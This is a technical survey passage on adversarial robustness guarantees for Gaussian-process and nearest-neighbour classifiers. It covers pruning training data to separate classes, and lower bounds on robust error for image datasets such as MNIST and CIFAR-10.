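Minimizing the bound means deleting nearly every training example. With only one example left from each class, 90 apart, the bound is 6.4%, the lowest this kernel and this attacker allow. At an input 15 away from the nearer example, the predicted mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is almost 1, so the sampling classifier picks a label almost at random. The ordinary classifier labels every input according to which of the two remaining pictures is nearer. Neither result raises the bound, so anyone who uses it to edit data needs a separate accuracy requirement.

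### A guarantee for the whole input domain

Smith and colleagues' ℓ0 guarantee avoids some of these problems because it also covers inputs far from the training set and its value depends on all the training examples. It gives a minimum number of features that an attacker must change to switch the classifier from one confident label to the opposite one with confidence.

"Confident" needs a definition that a designer can't easily exploit. Stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on complicated functions, shrinks all of a classifier's scores. If the threshold for confidence were fixed, enough regularisation would make confident mistakes impossible because the classifier would never be confident. Smith and colleagues instead set the thresholds using the classifier's own scores on the training examples. A successful attack has to move the predicted mean from the 5th percentile of those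 scores to the 95th, or the other way.

The algorithm relies on the predicted mean being a weighted sum of bumps, one for each training input. It works roughly as follows:

1. Pick one feature and ask how far the mean could rise if only that feature changed. For each bump, take the start and end positions that give the largest rise. What remains is a weighted sum of bumps over all the other features.
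2. Find a ceiling for that sum. With few features, the algorithm evaluates it on a grid and adds an allowance for peaks between grid points. With many features, it first projects the training inputs onto a few principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Projection never increases the distance between two inputs, so a sum of positive bumps can only grow and the ceiling stays valid. The algorithm deals with negative bumps by merging each with a nearby positive one.
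3. Cut the domain into slices along the chosen feature and repeat the calculation for every run of neighbouring slices. Without slices, the ceiling adds together rises that happen in different places. In an example with four well-separated bumps of height 1, the largest possible rise is about 1, the ceiling without slices is 4, and three slices bring it below 1.5.
4. Do this for every feature, sort the ceilings from largest to smallest, and add them up until the total reaches the gap between the two confidence thresholds. The number of features in the sum is the guarantee.

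Using more slices can also improve a guarantee without changing the classifier. On a dataset of Australian credit applications with 14 features, the gap between confident labels was 2.13. With a single slice, the ceiling for one feature was 2.48, so the algorithm could not rule out an attack on a single feature. With six slices, the ceiling fell to 2.08 and the guarantee rose to two features. A hundred slices lowered the ceiling to 1.88, and the running time rose from 49 seconds to 335.

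### Replacing the training set with a few representative inputs

This guarantee gets looser with more training examples, because the algorithm adds up a worst case for each one. Smith and colleagues therefore replaced the training set with inducing points, a small set of representative inputs. An optimiser places these points where they best fit the data, so they may not match any real example. In their list of limitations, the researchers mention up to 30 inducing points, though they used as many as 128 in one experiment.

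For the credit data, with 400 training examples and 100 slices, the results were:

| Inducing points | Accuracy | Guaranteed minimum number of features | Gap between confident labels | Ceiling on the change from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2 | 2.28 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 2.13 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 82% | 1 | 1.94 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 82% | 1 | 1.44 | 23.22 |
| 10 | 82% | 1 | 1.33 | 70.77 |

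Reducing the number of inducing points from ten to four lowers accuracy by two percentage points and raises the guarantee from one feature to two. Accuracy fell more on small handwritten digits (threes against fives, 1,000 training examples). Going from five inducing points to two raised the guaranteed minimum number of pixels an attacker needed from two to three, but lowered accuracy from over 90% to 78%.

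A search for actual attacks suggests that the improvement was real, and not an effect of the calculation like the one from extra slices. Smith and colleagues tested five million pairs of credit applications that differed in one, two or three features. For models with four or more inducing points, the smallest number of features changed in a successful attack matched the guarantee. The search found single-feature attacks on the models with six or more inducing points, but none on the model with four. With two inducing points, the smallest successful attack changed three features, so the guarantee was too cautious by one.

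Part of the explanation resembles the reasoning behind the closest-pair bound. More inducing points have to sit closer together, and the predicted curve has to be steeper between them. But using inducing points differs from deleting data, because all 400 credit applications still determine the weights of the bumps, and only the bumps' positions are reduced to a handful. Training on only four applications would produce a different and probably much worse model.

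The pattern also failed on a harder task. Smith and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 500 training examples and between 4 and 128 inducing points, and the guarantee reached two pixels only with 128. They called the result surprising and suspected that it was partly due to where the points were placed. The optimiser places the points to fit the data, and the researchers left placing them for robustness to future work. Doing so would be the most direct way to use a bound to design training data, since the inducing points are in effect a small synthetic training set.

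Kernel width again had a large effect. On full-size images of zeros and ones, with four inducing points, increasing the width from 2.2 to 10 raised the guarantee from 15 pixels to 76 and accuracy from 90.5% to 100%. Increasing it further to 21.5 lowered the guarantee to 44 pixels. In a separate test of how tight the guarantee was on zeros and ones, the guarantee was three pixels and an attack succeeded with five, so the true minimum number of pixels needed for an attack lay between three and five.

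The guarantee is not always informative. On a spam dataset with 57 features, it could not rule out a confident mistake after a change to one feature. It also applies only to two-class problems and does not cover an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, the usual threat for images.

### Checking an edit after retraining

A designer with a particular edit in mind can make it, retrain, and measure the effect on robustness. An attack is the quickest way to measure this, but it can miss adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) computes the range of class probabilities that a Gaussian-process classifier can give within a neighbourhood of an input. In a two-class problem, if the probability of the correct class stays above 50% throughout the neighbourhood, no attack within it can succeed.

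A branch-and-bound algorithm finds the range. To find the lowest probability in a box around the input, it first bounds the model's mean and variance over the whole box and uses these bounds to compute a lower bound on the probability. It then evaluates the model at a point in the box, which gives an upper bound on the minimum. If the two bounds are too far apart, it splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half, always working next on the box with the smallest lower bound. The algorithm provably narrows the gap to any chosen tolerance in finitely many steps, and stopping early still gives valid bounds. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and the later work extended it to more kernels and to regression.

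Patanè and colleagues compared their ranges with an attack that follows the gradient of the predicted mean, using four inputs from different datasets. For two of the inputs, the attack missed adversarial examples that branch and bound showed to exist. Near one of these two, the gradient pointed away from the decision boundary, so a larger perturbation radius did not help the attack. A designer who relied on the attack could easily have mistaken a harmful edit for a harmless one.

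The method is slow, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of features the attacker can change. For images, Patanè and colleagues therefore let the perturbation affect only the most prominent patches, about ten pixels in the examples they show. They had also shrunk the pictures to 14 by 14 pixels, because smaller pictures leave fewer kernel parameters to estimate and make the model numerically more stable. The results are exact for that restricted attacker, but an attacker who can change all 196 pixels could do more.

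They also tested directly how additional training data affects robustness. They trained classifiers on 250 to 7,500 images of digits or clothing, with 100 to 500 inducing points, and computed the gap between the highest and lowest probability around each of 50 test images. A smaller gap means a more robust model. With two of the three approximation methods, FIC and VAR, more training images generally made the model more robust, although VAR became numerically unstable above 2,500 images. With the third, DTC, robustness got slightly worse on digits and stayed about the same on clothing.

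Adding examples to a training set cannot increase its separation, so with ε and the kernel fixed, it cannot improve the closest-pair bound. In the FIC and VAR results, however, measured robustness around new inputs mostly improved as the training set grew. These results do not strictly contradict the bound, which concerns attacks that start at training examples, but they measure robustness from test images, and a designer cares about robustness on new inputs.

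Patanè and colleagues also found that the number of inducing points had little effect, which seems to conflict with the credit-data results. However, the credit-data experiment varied the number from 2 to 10 and let an attacker set a few features to any value, while Patanè and colleagues varied it from 100 to 500 and allowed small changes to a few selected pixels. The gain from using very few inducing points may well disappear long before the number reaches 100.

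The way the model is fitted can matter as much as the data. Using the same training examples, Patanè and colleagues made the classifier about five times more robust on digits and on a synthetic dataset by replacing the Laplace approximation, which Smith and colleagues used, with a more accurate one called expectation propagation. Comparing two datasets therefore requires keeping both the kernel and the fitting method fixed.

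The closest-pair bound covers only a single attempt, which matters when a classifier answers with a random draw. At the bound's lowest value of 6.4%, an attacker who submits the same perturbed input ten times and gets a fresh draw each time could still succeed at least once with a probability of up to 49%. Similarly, *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) explains that a model can be fairly safe at each point of a neighbourhood but unsafe over the neighbourhood as a whole. If each of ten independent points is safe with probability 0.85, all ten are safe with a probability of only about 0.20. The paper derives an upper bound on the probability that a function drawn from the Gaussian process changes by more than a chosen amount anywhere near a given input.

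Cardelli and colleagues also measured how training set size affects the model's uncertainty. For three test digits, they divided the highest variance in the neighbourhood by the variance at the digit itself. This ratio rose steadily as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images. Perturbed inputs therefore stood out more with more data, which could help a system that rejects uncertain inputs. The effect weakened quickly for kernels corresponding to deeper neural networks.

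Branch and bound can evaluate an edit, but it doesn't identify which edits to try. A training set of 1,000 examples allows 1,000 single removals and about 500,000 removals of pairs, and each would require refitting the model and computing a new set of ranges. So the method is practical only for a short list of edits that someone has chosen another way.

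## Removing examples until the classes are separated

The closest-pair formula gives a designer no reason to stop deleting examples. Researchers who study nearest-neighbour classifiers fix the perturbation radius $r$ in advance and stop deleting once all remaining examples with different labels are more than $2r$ apart.

For a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, this gives a guarantee without any allowance ε for the other examples. Let the separation be $d$, and suppose a new input lies at distance $t$ from a training example with the correct label. After the attacker moves the input by $\rho$, it is at most $t + \rho$ from that example and at least $d - t - \rho$ from every example of another class. The label cannot change as long as

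$$\rho < \frac{d}{2} - t.$$

Like the closest-pair bound, this is only useful for new inputs close to training examples of their own class.

### Nearest neighbours and noisy labels

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri studied the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the $k$ closest training examples. They proved that for a fixed $k$, the distance an attacker must move an input to change its predicted label shrinks to zero as the training set grows, wherever both labels have some chance of occurring. They assumed that the inputs have a density and that the label probabilities vary continuously.

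Suppose a tenth of the labels in some region are wrong at random. With enough data, any input will have a spot very near it where all $k$ closest examples carry the wrong label, and the attacker only has to move the input there. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this. With $k = 1$, the classifier still gets 82% of new inputs in the region right, because its answer matches the input's label when both are correct (81%) or both are wrong (1%).

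Taking the vote among more neighbors makes the classifier more robust. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that it becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier, which gives the more probable label at every input, if the number of neighbors $k$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{D n \log n}$ for $n$ examples with $D$ features. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that expression is about 41,000 even before multiplying by the theorem's constant. A vote among four fifths of the training set would classify pictures poorly.

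They therefore kept $k = 1$ and changed the training set:

1. For each training example, take a vote among a moderate number of neighbours, and record the winning label only if the vote is lopsided.
2. Protect the example if its own label matches the recorded one and every example within distance $r$ has the same recorded label.
3. Delete as few unprotected examples as possible, so that no two examples with different labels lie within $r$ of each other.
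4. Run one-nearest-neighbour on the rest.

With the settings in their experiments and 2,000 training examples, the vote in step 1 involves about 157 neighbours, and about 95% of them must agree. The theorem guarantees a radius close to $r$, with high probability, for inputs well inside a region where one label clearly predominates and training data are dense.

In tests on two interleaved half-moons and on the ages of abalones, the method beat plain one-nearest-neighbour at every radius. It also beat a version with adversarial examples added to the training set. On handwritten ones and sevens, it did slightly worse than these baselines at small radii and better at large ones.

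One of the main attacks in these tests moved each input directly towards the closest training example of the other class. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that this can overstate robustness by an arbitrarily large factor, because a shorter route may lie in another direction. They compute robustness exactly by taking each opposite example in turn and finding the smallest change that brings the input closer to it than to any example of the input's own class. This takes polynomial time, whereas the same problem is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks. In a sample of these calculations on MNIST, the changed input was equally far from the opposite example and an average of about 50 examples of its original class, so the robustness of a single image can depend on dozens of training examples.

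They also give a quick certificate. For an input $z$, let $x_i$ range over the training examples of its own class and $x_j$ over the others. No change smaller than

$$\min_j \max_i \frac{\|z - x_j\|^2 - \|z - x_i\|^2}{2\|x_j - x_i\|}$$

can flip the label, provided the value is positive. Each fraction is the distance from $z$ to the plane halfway between $x_i$ and $x_j$. Deleting an opposite example can only raise this value, and deleting an example of the input's own class can only lower it. Every deletion therefore makes one class safer at the other's expense, and the designer has to decide which examples to give up.

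### The conflict graph

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) drops the protected examples from the rule and turns it into a preprocessing step for any classifier, called adversarial pruning. The method builds a conflict graph, in which each training example is a node and an edge joins any two examples that have different labels and lie within $2r$ of each other. It then deletes the smallest set of examples that leaves no conflict and trains the classifier on the rest.

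Suppose six examples lie on a line, with positives at 0, 1 and 2 and negatives at 1.5, 2.4 and 6, and the perturbation radius is 0.5. Two examples conflict if they have different labels and are at most 1 apart. The conflicts are 1 with 1.5, 1.5 with 2, and 2 with 2.4. Deleting the examples at 1.5 and 2 resolves all three.

Before the deletion, the one-nearest-neighbour classifier has decision boundaries at 1.25, 1.75 and 2.2, and only the examples at 0 and 6 are safe from an attacker with radius 0.5. Afterwards the only boundary is at 1.7, and all four remaining examples are safe, but the classifier gets both deleted examples wrong. On the original six examples, robust error falls from four in six to two in six, while ordinary error rises from zero to two in six. No classifier can have a lower robust error on these six inputs, because the conflicting pairs (1, 1.5) and (2, 2.4) share no example,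 and every classifier makes at least one robust error on each pair.

However, two other pairs of deletions would also resolve every conflict:

| Examples to delete | Positives left | Negatives left | Separation | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2 | 0, 1 | 2.4, 6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 and 2.4 | 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.5, 2.4, 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The resulting classifiers disagree about every input between 0.75 and 4, and adversarial pruning has no rule for choosing among them. A designer who broke the tie with the closest-pair bound would choose the middle row, which leaves only one negative example. Adding a single positive example at 3.2 would also break the tie, because deleting 1.5 and 2.4 would then be the only solution with two deletions, and the boundary would move to 4.6. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had warned that the largest separated subset is unstable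 even in large samples, so they protected examples with clear labels.

With two classes, a computer can find a smallest set of deletions efficiently. Conflicts that share no example each need their own deletion, so the number of deletions must be at least the size of the largest collection of such conflicts, called a maximum matching. Kőnig's theorem states that this minimum is always achievable when every conflict links an example in one class to an example in the other. The standard matching algorithm takes time proportional to the number of conflicts times the square root of the number of examples.

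With three classes the theorem no longer applies. If three examples, one from each class, all conflict with one another, the largest matching contains one conflict, but resolving all three conflicts takes two deletions. Finding the smallest set of examples to delete is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every dataset. A simple alternative is to pick any remaining conflict, delete both examples and repeat, which deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. On the six-point example, this method deletes two examples if it starts with the conflict between 1.5 and 2, and four if it starts with the one between 1 and 1.5. The remaining examples are separated either way, so the guarantee still holds, but deleting more examples than necessary lowers accuracy.

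The idea of deleting examples to create a gap predates its use against attackers. *Nearly optimal classification for semimetrics* (2015) used it to bound the ordinary error of nearest-neighbour classifiers, and counted every deleted example as a potential mistake. *Active Nearest-Neighbor Learning in Metric Spaces* (2016) encountered the same obstacle with more than two classes.

### What pruning gained and cost on nine datasets

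Yang and colleagues tested adversarial pruning on nine two-class datasets with features scaled to run from 0 to 1. They reduced the image datasets to 25 features each. For one-nearest-neighbour, they computed the smallest ℓ∞ change that flips the label, using an exact attack, and averaged it over 100 test inputs that the classifier got right. With a pruning radius of 0.3, the results were:

| Dataset | Share of training examples deleted | Accuracy before and after | Average smallest successful change before and after |
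|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 7% | 80.5%, 82.0% | 0.151, 0.249 |
| Breast cancer | 2% | 95.0%, 95.0% | 0.137, 0.193 |
| Forest cover | 29% | 72.5%, 68.5% | 0.066, 0.289 |
| Diabetes | 33% | 69.5%, 66.0% | 0.035, 0.164 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 39% | 80.0%, 76.5% | 0.029, 0.075 |
| Dresses and sandals | 13% | 100%, 98.0% | 0.075, 0.089 |
| Fourclass | 32% | 100%, 75.0% | 0.090, 0.278 |
| Half-moons | 43% | 92.0%, 84.0% | 0.058, 0.161 |
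| Digits 1 and 7 | 14% | 97.5%, 96.5% | 0.070, 0.097 |

Removing examples increased robustness on all nine datasets. It did not lower accuracy on the two medical and financial datasets at the top, but on Fourclass accuracy fell by 25 percentage points.

The largest relative gain was nearly fivefold, on the diabetes data, but most of the apparent robustness there probably comes from a classifier that hardly ever gives the rarer label. A classifier that always gives the more common label also gets 66.0% of those test inputs right. Pruning left 379 of 568 training examples, only nine more than at a radius of 0.5, where the three-nearest-neighbour classifier gave every input the same label. The averages also leave out inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so they don't show whether robust error fell.

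On the image datasets the gains were small, partly because Yang and colleagues measured conflicts in the ℓ∞ norm while their nearest-neighbour classifier uses Euclidean distance. Separating the classes by more than 0.6 in ℓ∞ guarantees a Euclidean robustness radius of 0.3 at the training examples. With 25 features, a change can be five times as large in the Euclidean norm as in ℓ∞, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is only 0.06.

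The effect of pruning depends heavily on the radius. At a radius of 0.1, pruning deleted three of the 13,007 digits and barely changed the classifier. At 0.5, twice the radius spans a feature's whole range, so almost any two examples with opposite labels can conflict. On three datasets, pruning at this radius left the training set so unbalanced that Yang and colleagues reported no robustness figure.

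The exact attack also allowed a fairer test of the earlier method by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri. On the digits, undefended one-nearest-neighbour withstood an average change of 0.070, less than half the 0.161 estimated with the straight-line attack. Their method still improved robustness on all nine datasets. Adversarial pruning matched it on four and did better on five. Adding adversarial examples to the training set made one-nearest-neighbour less robust on eight of the nine, which is consistent with the fact that adding examples never increases the separation between classes.

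Yang and colleagues also trained three-nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and random forests on the same pruned datasets. All of them became more robust, by factors of between 1.04 and 4.5, although the figures for three-nearest-neighbour and random forests come from an approximate attack that may miss smaller successful changes. Decision trees sometimes lost more accuracy than one-nearest-neighbour. On the half-moons, a tree's accuracy fell from 95% to 67%, while one-nearest-neighbour was still 84% accurate with the same pruned data. Changing how a tree chooses its thresholds, without changing the data, gave more robust trees than pruning did on three of the nine datasets. On the digits, it increased the average smallest successful change by a factor of 4.0, compared with 1.3 for pruning.

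A more recent comparison is less favourable to pruning. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) compares methods for classifying 569 breast tumours as benign or malignant from three measurements. It averages the test error over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08 and 100 random splits of the data. Pruned nearest-neighbour classifiers had an error of 8.9%, and the 2018 method had 9.6%. Two forms of adversarial training for neural networks had lower errors, 6.8% and 7.0%, even though nearest neighbours should do well with so few features.

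Zhang and colleagues' own method did best in that comparison, at 6.4%. It fits simple curves to the labels within cells of the input space, choosing the cell size by robust error on held-out examples, and does not delete examples because they conflict. Averaging over more neighbours can have the same effect as deleting examples. In the six-point example, a majority vote among the three closest examples, with none deleted, has a single boundary at 1.7, the same as the first pruned classifier.

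### Guarantees with unlimited data

Pruning aims at what Yang and colleagues call the r-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest robust error at radius $r$. To find it, one would choose a region $S_j$ of input space for each label $j$ so as to solve

$$\max_{S_1, \dots, S_C} \; \sum_{j=1}^{C} \Pr(x \in S_j,\; y = j) \qquad \text{with all regions at least } 2r \text{ apart.}$$

Replacing the probabilities with counts of training examples turns this into adversarial pruning.

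The r-optimal classifier can be very different from the Bayes classifier. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example in which the more probable label alternates in stripes narrower than the distance an attacker can move an input. The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable label in each stripe, so an attacker can change its prediction on any input, and its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a robust accuracy of 50%.

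Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that, with two classes, pruning followed by $k$-nearest neighbours converges to the best possible robust accuracy, measured at a radius just below $r$. This holds for every distribution, provided that $k$ becomes a vanishing share of the training set as the set grows, so $k = 1$ is enough. Pruning followed by a weighted vote, in which a kernel sets each example's weight, also converges to this accuracy if the kernel decays faster than any power of distance, as the Gaussian kernel does, and its width shrinks to zero. If the classes are already more than $2r$ apart in the distribution, neither method needs pruning.

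These guarantees are distribution-free in a weak sense. For any distribution, some number of examples is enough, but that number depends on the distribution and the theorems do not give it.

Perfectly separated data do not help every method. A histogram classifier divides the input space into cells and takes a vote in each. Suppose all positives lie between 0 and 0.25 and all negatives between 0.5 and 1. The cell between the two groups stays empty however large the training set is, and if empty cells count as negative by default, a positive input at 0.24 is only 0.01 from being misclassified. On noise-free half-moons, the robust accuracy of nearest neighbours rose towards 100% as the training set grew, while the histogram's fell to about 50%. On noisy half-moons with pruning, robust accuracy was about 80% for nearest neighbours and about 70% for the histogram.

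A single radius for the whole dataset is too large where the classes nearly touch and needlessly small where they are far apart. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, therefore dropped both the radius and the pruning. Their target classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data occur and gives every other input the label of the nearest point where data occur. It keeps the highest possible accuracy and is only as robust as that accuracy allows.

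Nearest neighbours converge to this target for every distribution if and only if $k$ grows faster than $\log n$ and $k/n$ tends to zero. This requirement is far weaker than the one from 2018, so a designer with enough data can leave noisy examples in and let the vote outweigh them. Weighted votes with a Gaussian kernel also converge if the kernel's width shrinks slowly enough. In a small test on circles with a fifth of the labels flipped, a vote with an exponential kernel approached the best possible robust accuracy of 80%, while a vote with a kernel that decayed too slowly did not.

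### How far the robust boundary moves

Even with unlimited data, pruning gives up some accuracy for robustness. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bounded how far the decision boundary of the classifier with the lowest robust error can lie from the Bayes boundary. The distance is at most a constant times $r$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, or a constant times $\sqrt{r}$ if it has corners. Earlier work by two of them had an exponent of $1/(D+2)$, which makes the bound almost uninformative when there are many features.

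The proof for smooth boundaries uses the point where the robust boundary deviates most. If the deviation were much larger than $r$, removing a ball from the decision region there would lower the robust error, contradicting the assumption that this error was already minimal.

Accuracy falls by less than the distance suggests, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary. The share of inputs in a strip of width $w$ along the boundary is proportional to $w$, and so is the difference between the two classes' probabilities there. The extra error is therefore of order $w^2$, or $r^2$ for a smooth boundary.

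Unlike the convergence theorems for pruning, this result needs assumptions about the distribution. The class densities must be continuous, and near the boundary their difference must grow at least in proportion to the distance from it. The constants also depend on the distribution. If the classes form stripes narrower than the radius, the robust boundary can disappear, so the result is informative only when the radius is small compared with the details of the true boundary.

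Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. For a smooth boundary, it needs roughly $r^{-2D}$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $r$ is the radius and $D$ is the number of features. At a radius of 0.1, that is a million examples for three features and $10^{50}$ for the 25 features of Yang and colleagues' reduced images.

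Zhang and colleagues separate the two costs in a way that holds for every two-class distribution and every classifier. Let $E$ be the classifier's ordinary error beyond that of the Bayes classifier, and let $B$ be the share of inputs that have a different prediction somewhere within the radius. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E + B) \;\le\; \text{robust error} - \text{Bayes error} \;\le\; E + B.$$

Pruning usually lowers $B$ and raises $E$, so it helps when $B$ falls by more than $E$ rises. Zhang and colleagues also derive the best achievable rate for $B + E$ under assumptions about smoothness and density. One part of this rate shrinks as the training set grows. The other part depends on the radius and remains even if the distribution is known exactly, so data editing cannot remove it in the worst case.

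### Classifiers that do not decide by nearby examples

The convergence proofs for pruning rely on faraway examples losing their influence. The classifier has to be a vote with non-negative weights, and at every input the attacker can reach, the total weight of examples beyond any fixed distance must go to zero as the training set grows. Histograms don't meet this requirement at every such input. When the requirement is met and all the examples near an input have the same label, the vote is certain to settle on that label once the distant examples have too little weight to change it.

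A Gaussian process does not fit this description, even with a Gaussian kernel. Its predicted mean is also a weighted sum of the training labels, but the inverse of the kernel matrix can make some weights negative. In the earlier example with opposite labels at 0 and 0.5, adding a positive example at 1 lowered the prediction at 0.1. That cannot happen in a kernel-weighted vote, where another positive example always raises the positive share. Pruning a Gaussian process's training set increases the separation but does not control ε.

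Linear classifiers and neural networks resemble a local vote even less. Suppose the training set contains a positive example at (1, 0.01) and a negative one at (−1, −0.01). They are about 2 apart, so at a radius of 0.5 they do not conflict and neither is deleted. A classifier that uses the sign of the second feature labels both correctly, but an attacker can flip either label by changing that feature by just over 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of the first feature would withstand a change of almost 1. Separated data make the robust classifier possible, but training may still produce the fragile one unless something limits how quickly the output can change between examples.

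## How much there is to remove in real datasets

Adversarial pruning deletes examples only where classes conflict, so its effect depends on how many conflicts a dataset contains. Standard image datasets contain almost none at the perturbation radii that researchers usually test.

### The lowest robust error of any classifier

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal derived their limit from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. For a dataset with two classes of equal size, this amounts to pairing every positive example with a negative one. A pair is free if the attacker can move both examples to the same point, and costs 1 otherwise. If $C$ is the lowest possible average cost per pair, the lowest robust error of any classifier is

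$$\frac{1 - C}{2}.$$

In the six-point example, the positives are at 0, 1 and 2, the negatives are at 1.5, 2.4 and 6, and the radius is 0.5. A pair therefore counts as 0 if its members are at most 1 apart, and as 1 otherwise. The pairing with the smallest total matches 1 with 1.5, 2 with 2.4, and 0 with 6. Only the last pair counts as 1, so $C$ is 1/3. The limit is also 1/3, or two examples in six, and adversarial pruning also deletes two.

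The two numbers agree for any two classes of equal size. Suppose each class has $n$ examples and the optimal pairing contains $m$ free pairs. Then $C = 1 - m/n$ and the limit is $m/(2n)$, or $m$ errors among the $2n$ examples. No classifier can make fewer, because each free pair forces at least one robust error. The free pairs are also the largest set of conflicts that share no example, so by Kőnig's theorem pruning needs exactly $m$ deletions. After these deletions, the attacker cannot bring together any two remaining examples with different labels, so a classifier can correctly label the whole neighbourhood of every remaining example and make errors only on the $m$ deleted ones.

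The argument from conflicts also works for classes of unequal size, so the shares of points deleted in the nine-dataset pruning test are also lower bounds on robust error. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, every classifier has a robust error of at least 43% on the half-moons training set and at least 7% on the Australian credit data.

### Limits on image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for classes 3 and 7 of three image datasets, using 2,000 training images per class. These classes are the digits three and seven in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the limit for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is zero at almost every radius below 0.5. At 0.5 it jumps to 50%, because an attacker can then turn any image into uniform grey. For cats and horses the limit stays at zero up to about 0.2, more than six times the usual radius of 8/255.

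Against ℓ2 attacks, the limit rises more gradually, and it reaches 50% at a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 classes are the best separated, but CIFAR-10 was the hardest dataset to train on. Adversarial training stopped converging at a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. This comparison is rough because the networks differed.

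With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to move three or more examples to the same point. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, therefore replaced the conflict graph with a hypergraph, which can join whole groups of examples. A group $e$ consists of examples from different classes that the attacker can move to one common point, and a single example also counts as a group. Let $p_v$ be the share of the data at example $v$, and let $q_v$ be the probability that a classifier, which may choose labels at random, gets $v$ right under the worst attack. The limit is one minus the value of

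$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \;\text{ for every group } e.$$

Suppose three examples, each from a different class, are all a distance of 1 apart. An attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.55 can move any two of them to the same point, but moving all three there would take a radius of 0.577. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each meeting point gets every example right half the time, so the lower limit on error is 50%. Pruning would have to delete two of the three examples, or 67%. With two classes, random choices never help and the limit always equals the share that pruning deletes, but with three or more it can be lower.

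For the MNIST digits one, four and seven, Dai and colleagues found these limits:

| ℓ2 radius | All training images | 1,000 training images per class | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| 4 | not computed | 40.8% | 39.9% |

The limits are higher for the full training set than for the smaller samples. A limit computed from a sample is on average too low for the distribution the sample came from, because the best classifier for that sample can fit its chance patterns. A limit of zero on fifty thousand images therefore doesn't prove that the limit is zero for all the images a classifier will be given.

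The exact calculation quickly becomes too slow. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4, using only pairs of examples took about three minutes, adding groups of three took almost three hours, and adding groups of four did not finish within a day. The larger groups matter little at smaller radii. At a radius of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and including them did not change the result. A designer can therefore normally work with the ordinary conflict graph, which uses only pairs.

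Trained classifiers have robust errors far above these limits. Dai and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any difference between a network's predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy. At a radius where the limit is close to zero, the network's robust error was about 60% on its training images, compared with 67% for guessing. The best certified classifiers on a public leaderboard had robust errors of 44% on MNIST at a radius of 2 and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1. Dai and colleagues put the limit at zero in both cases, although their three-class figure of 0.45% suggests it is slightly above zero for MNIST.

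They also tried the data edit that the limit suggests, removing every CIFAR-10 training example that the optimal classifier cannot always get right at a radius of 3 and training on the rest. Robust error on the full training set rose from 57% to 64%. The second network never saw the removed examples, which may explain part of the increase, but removing them did not make the remaining task easy enough to compensate.

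### Measured separation

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the separation of four image datasets directly. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet consists of nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, which the researchers shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Dataset | Twice the attack radius | Separation of the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Separation with random labels |
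|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With a few faulty images excluded, as in the third column, the separation of every dataset is more than twice the attack radius. The conflict graph then has no edges, so pruning removes nothing and the limit is zero. On CIFAR-10, pruning would remove no images until the radius reached 0.106, or about 27/255. Restricted ImageNet would have no conflicts even at the more common ImageNet radius of 4/255.

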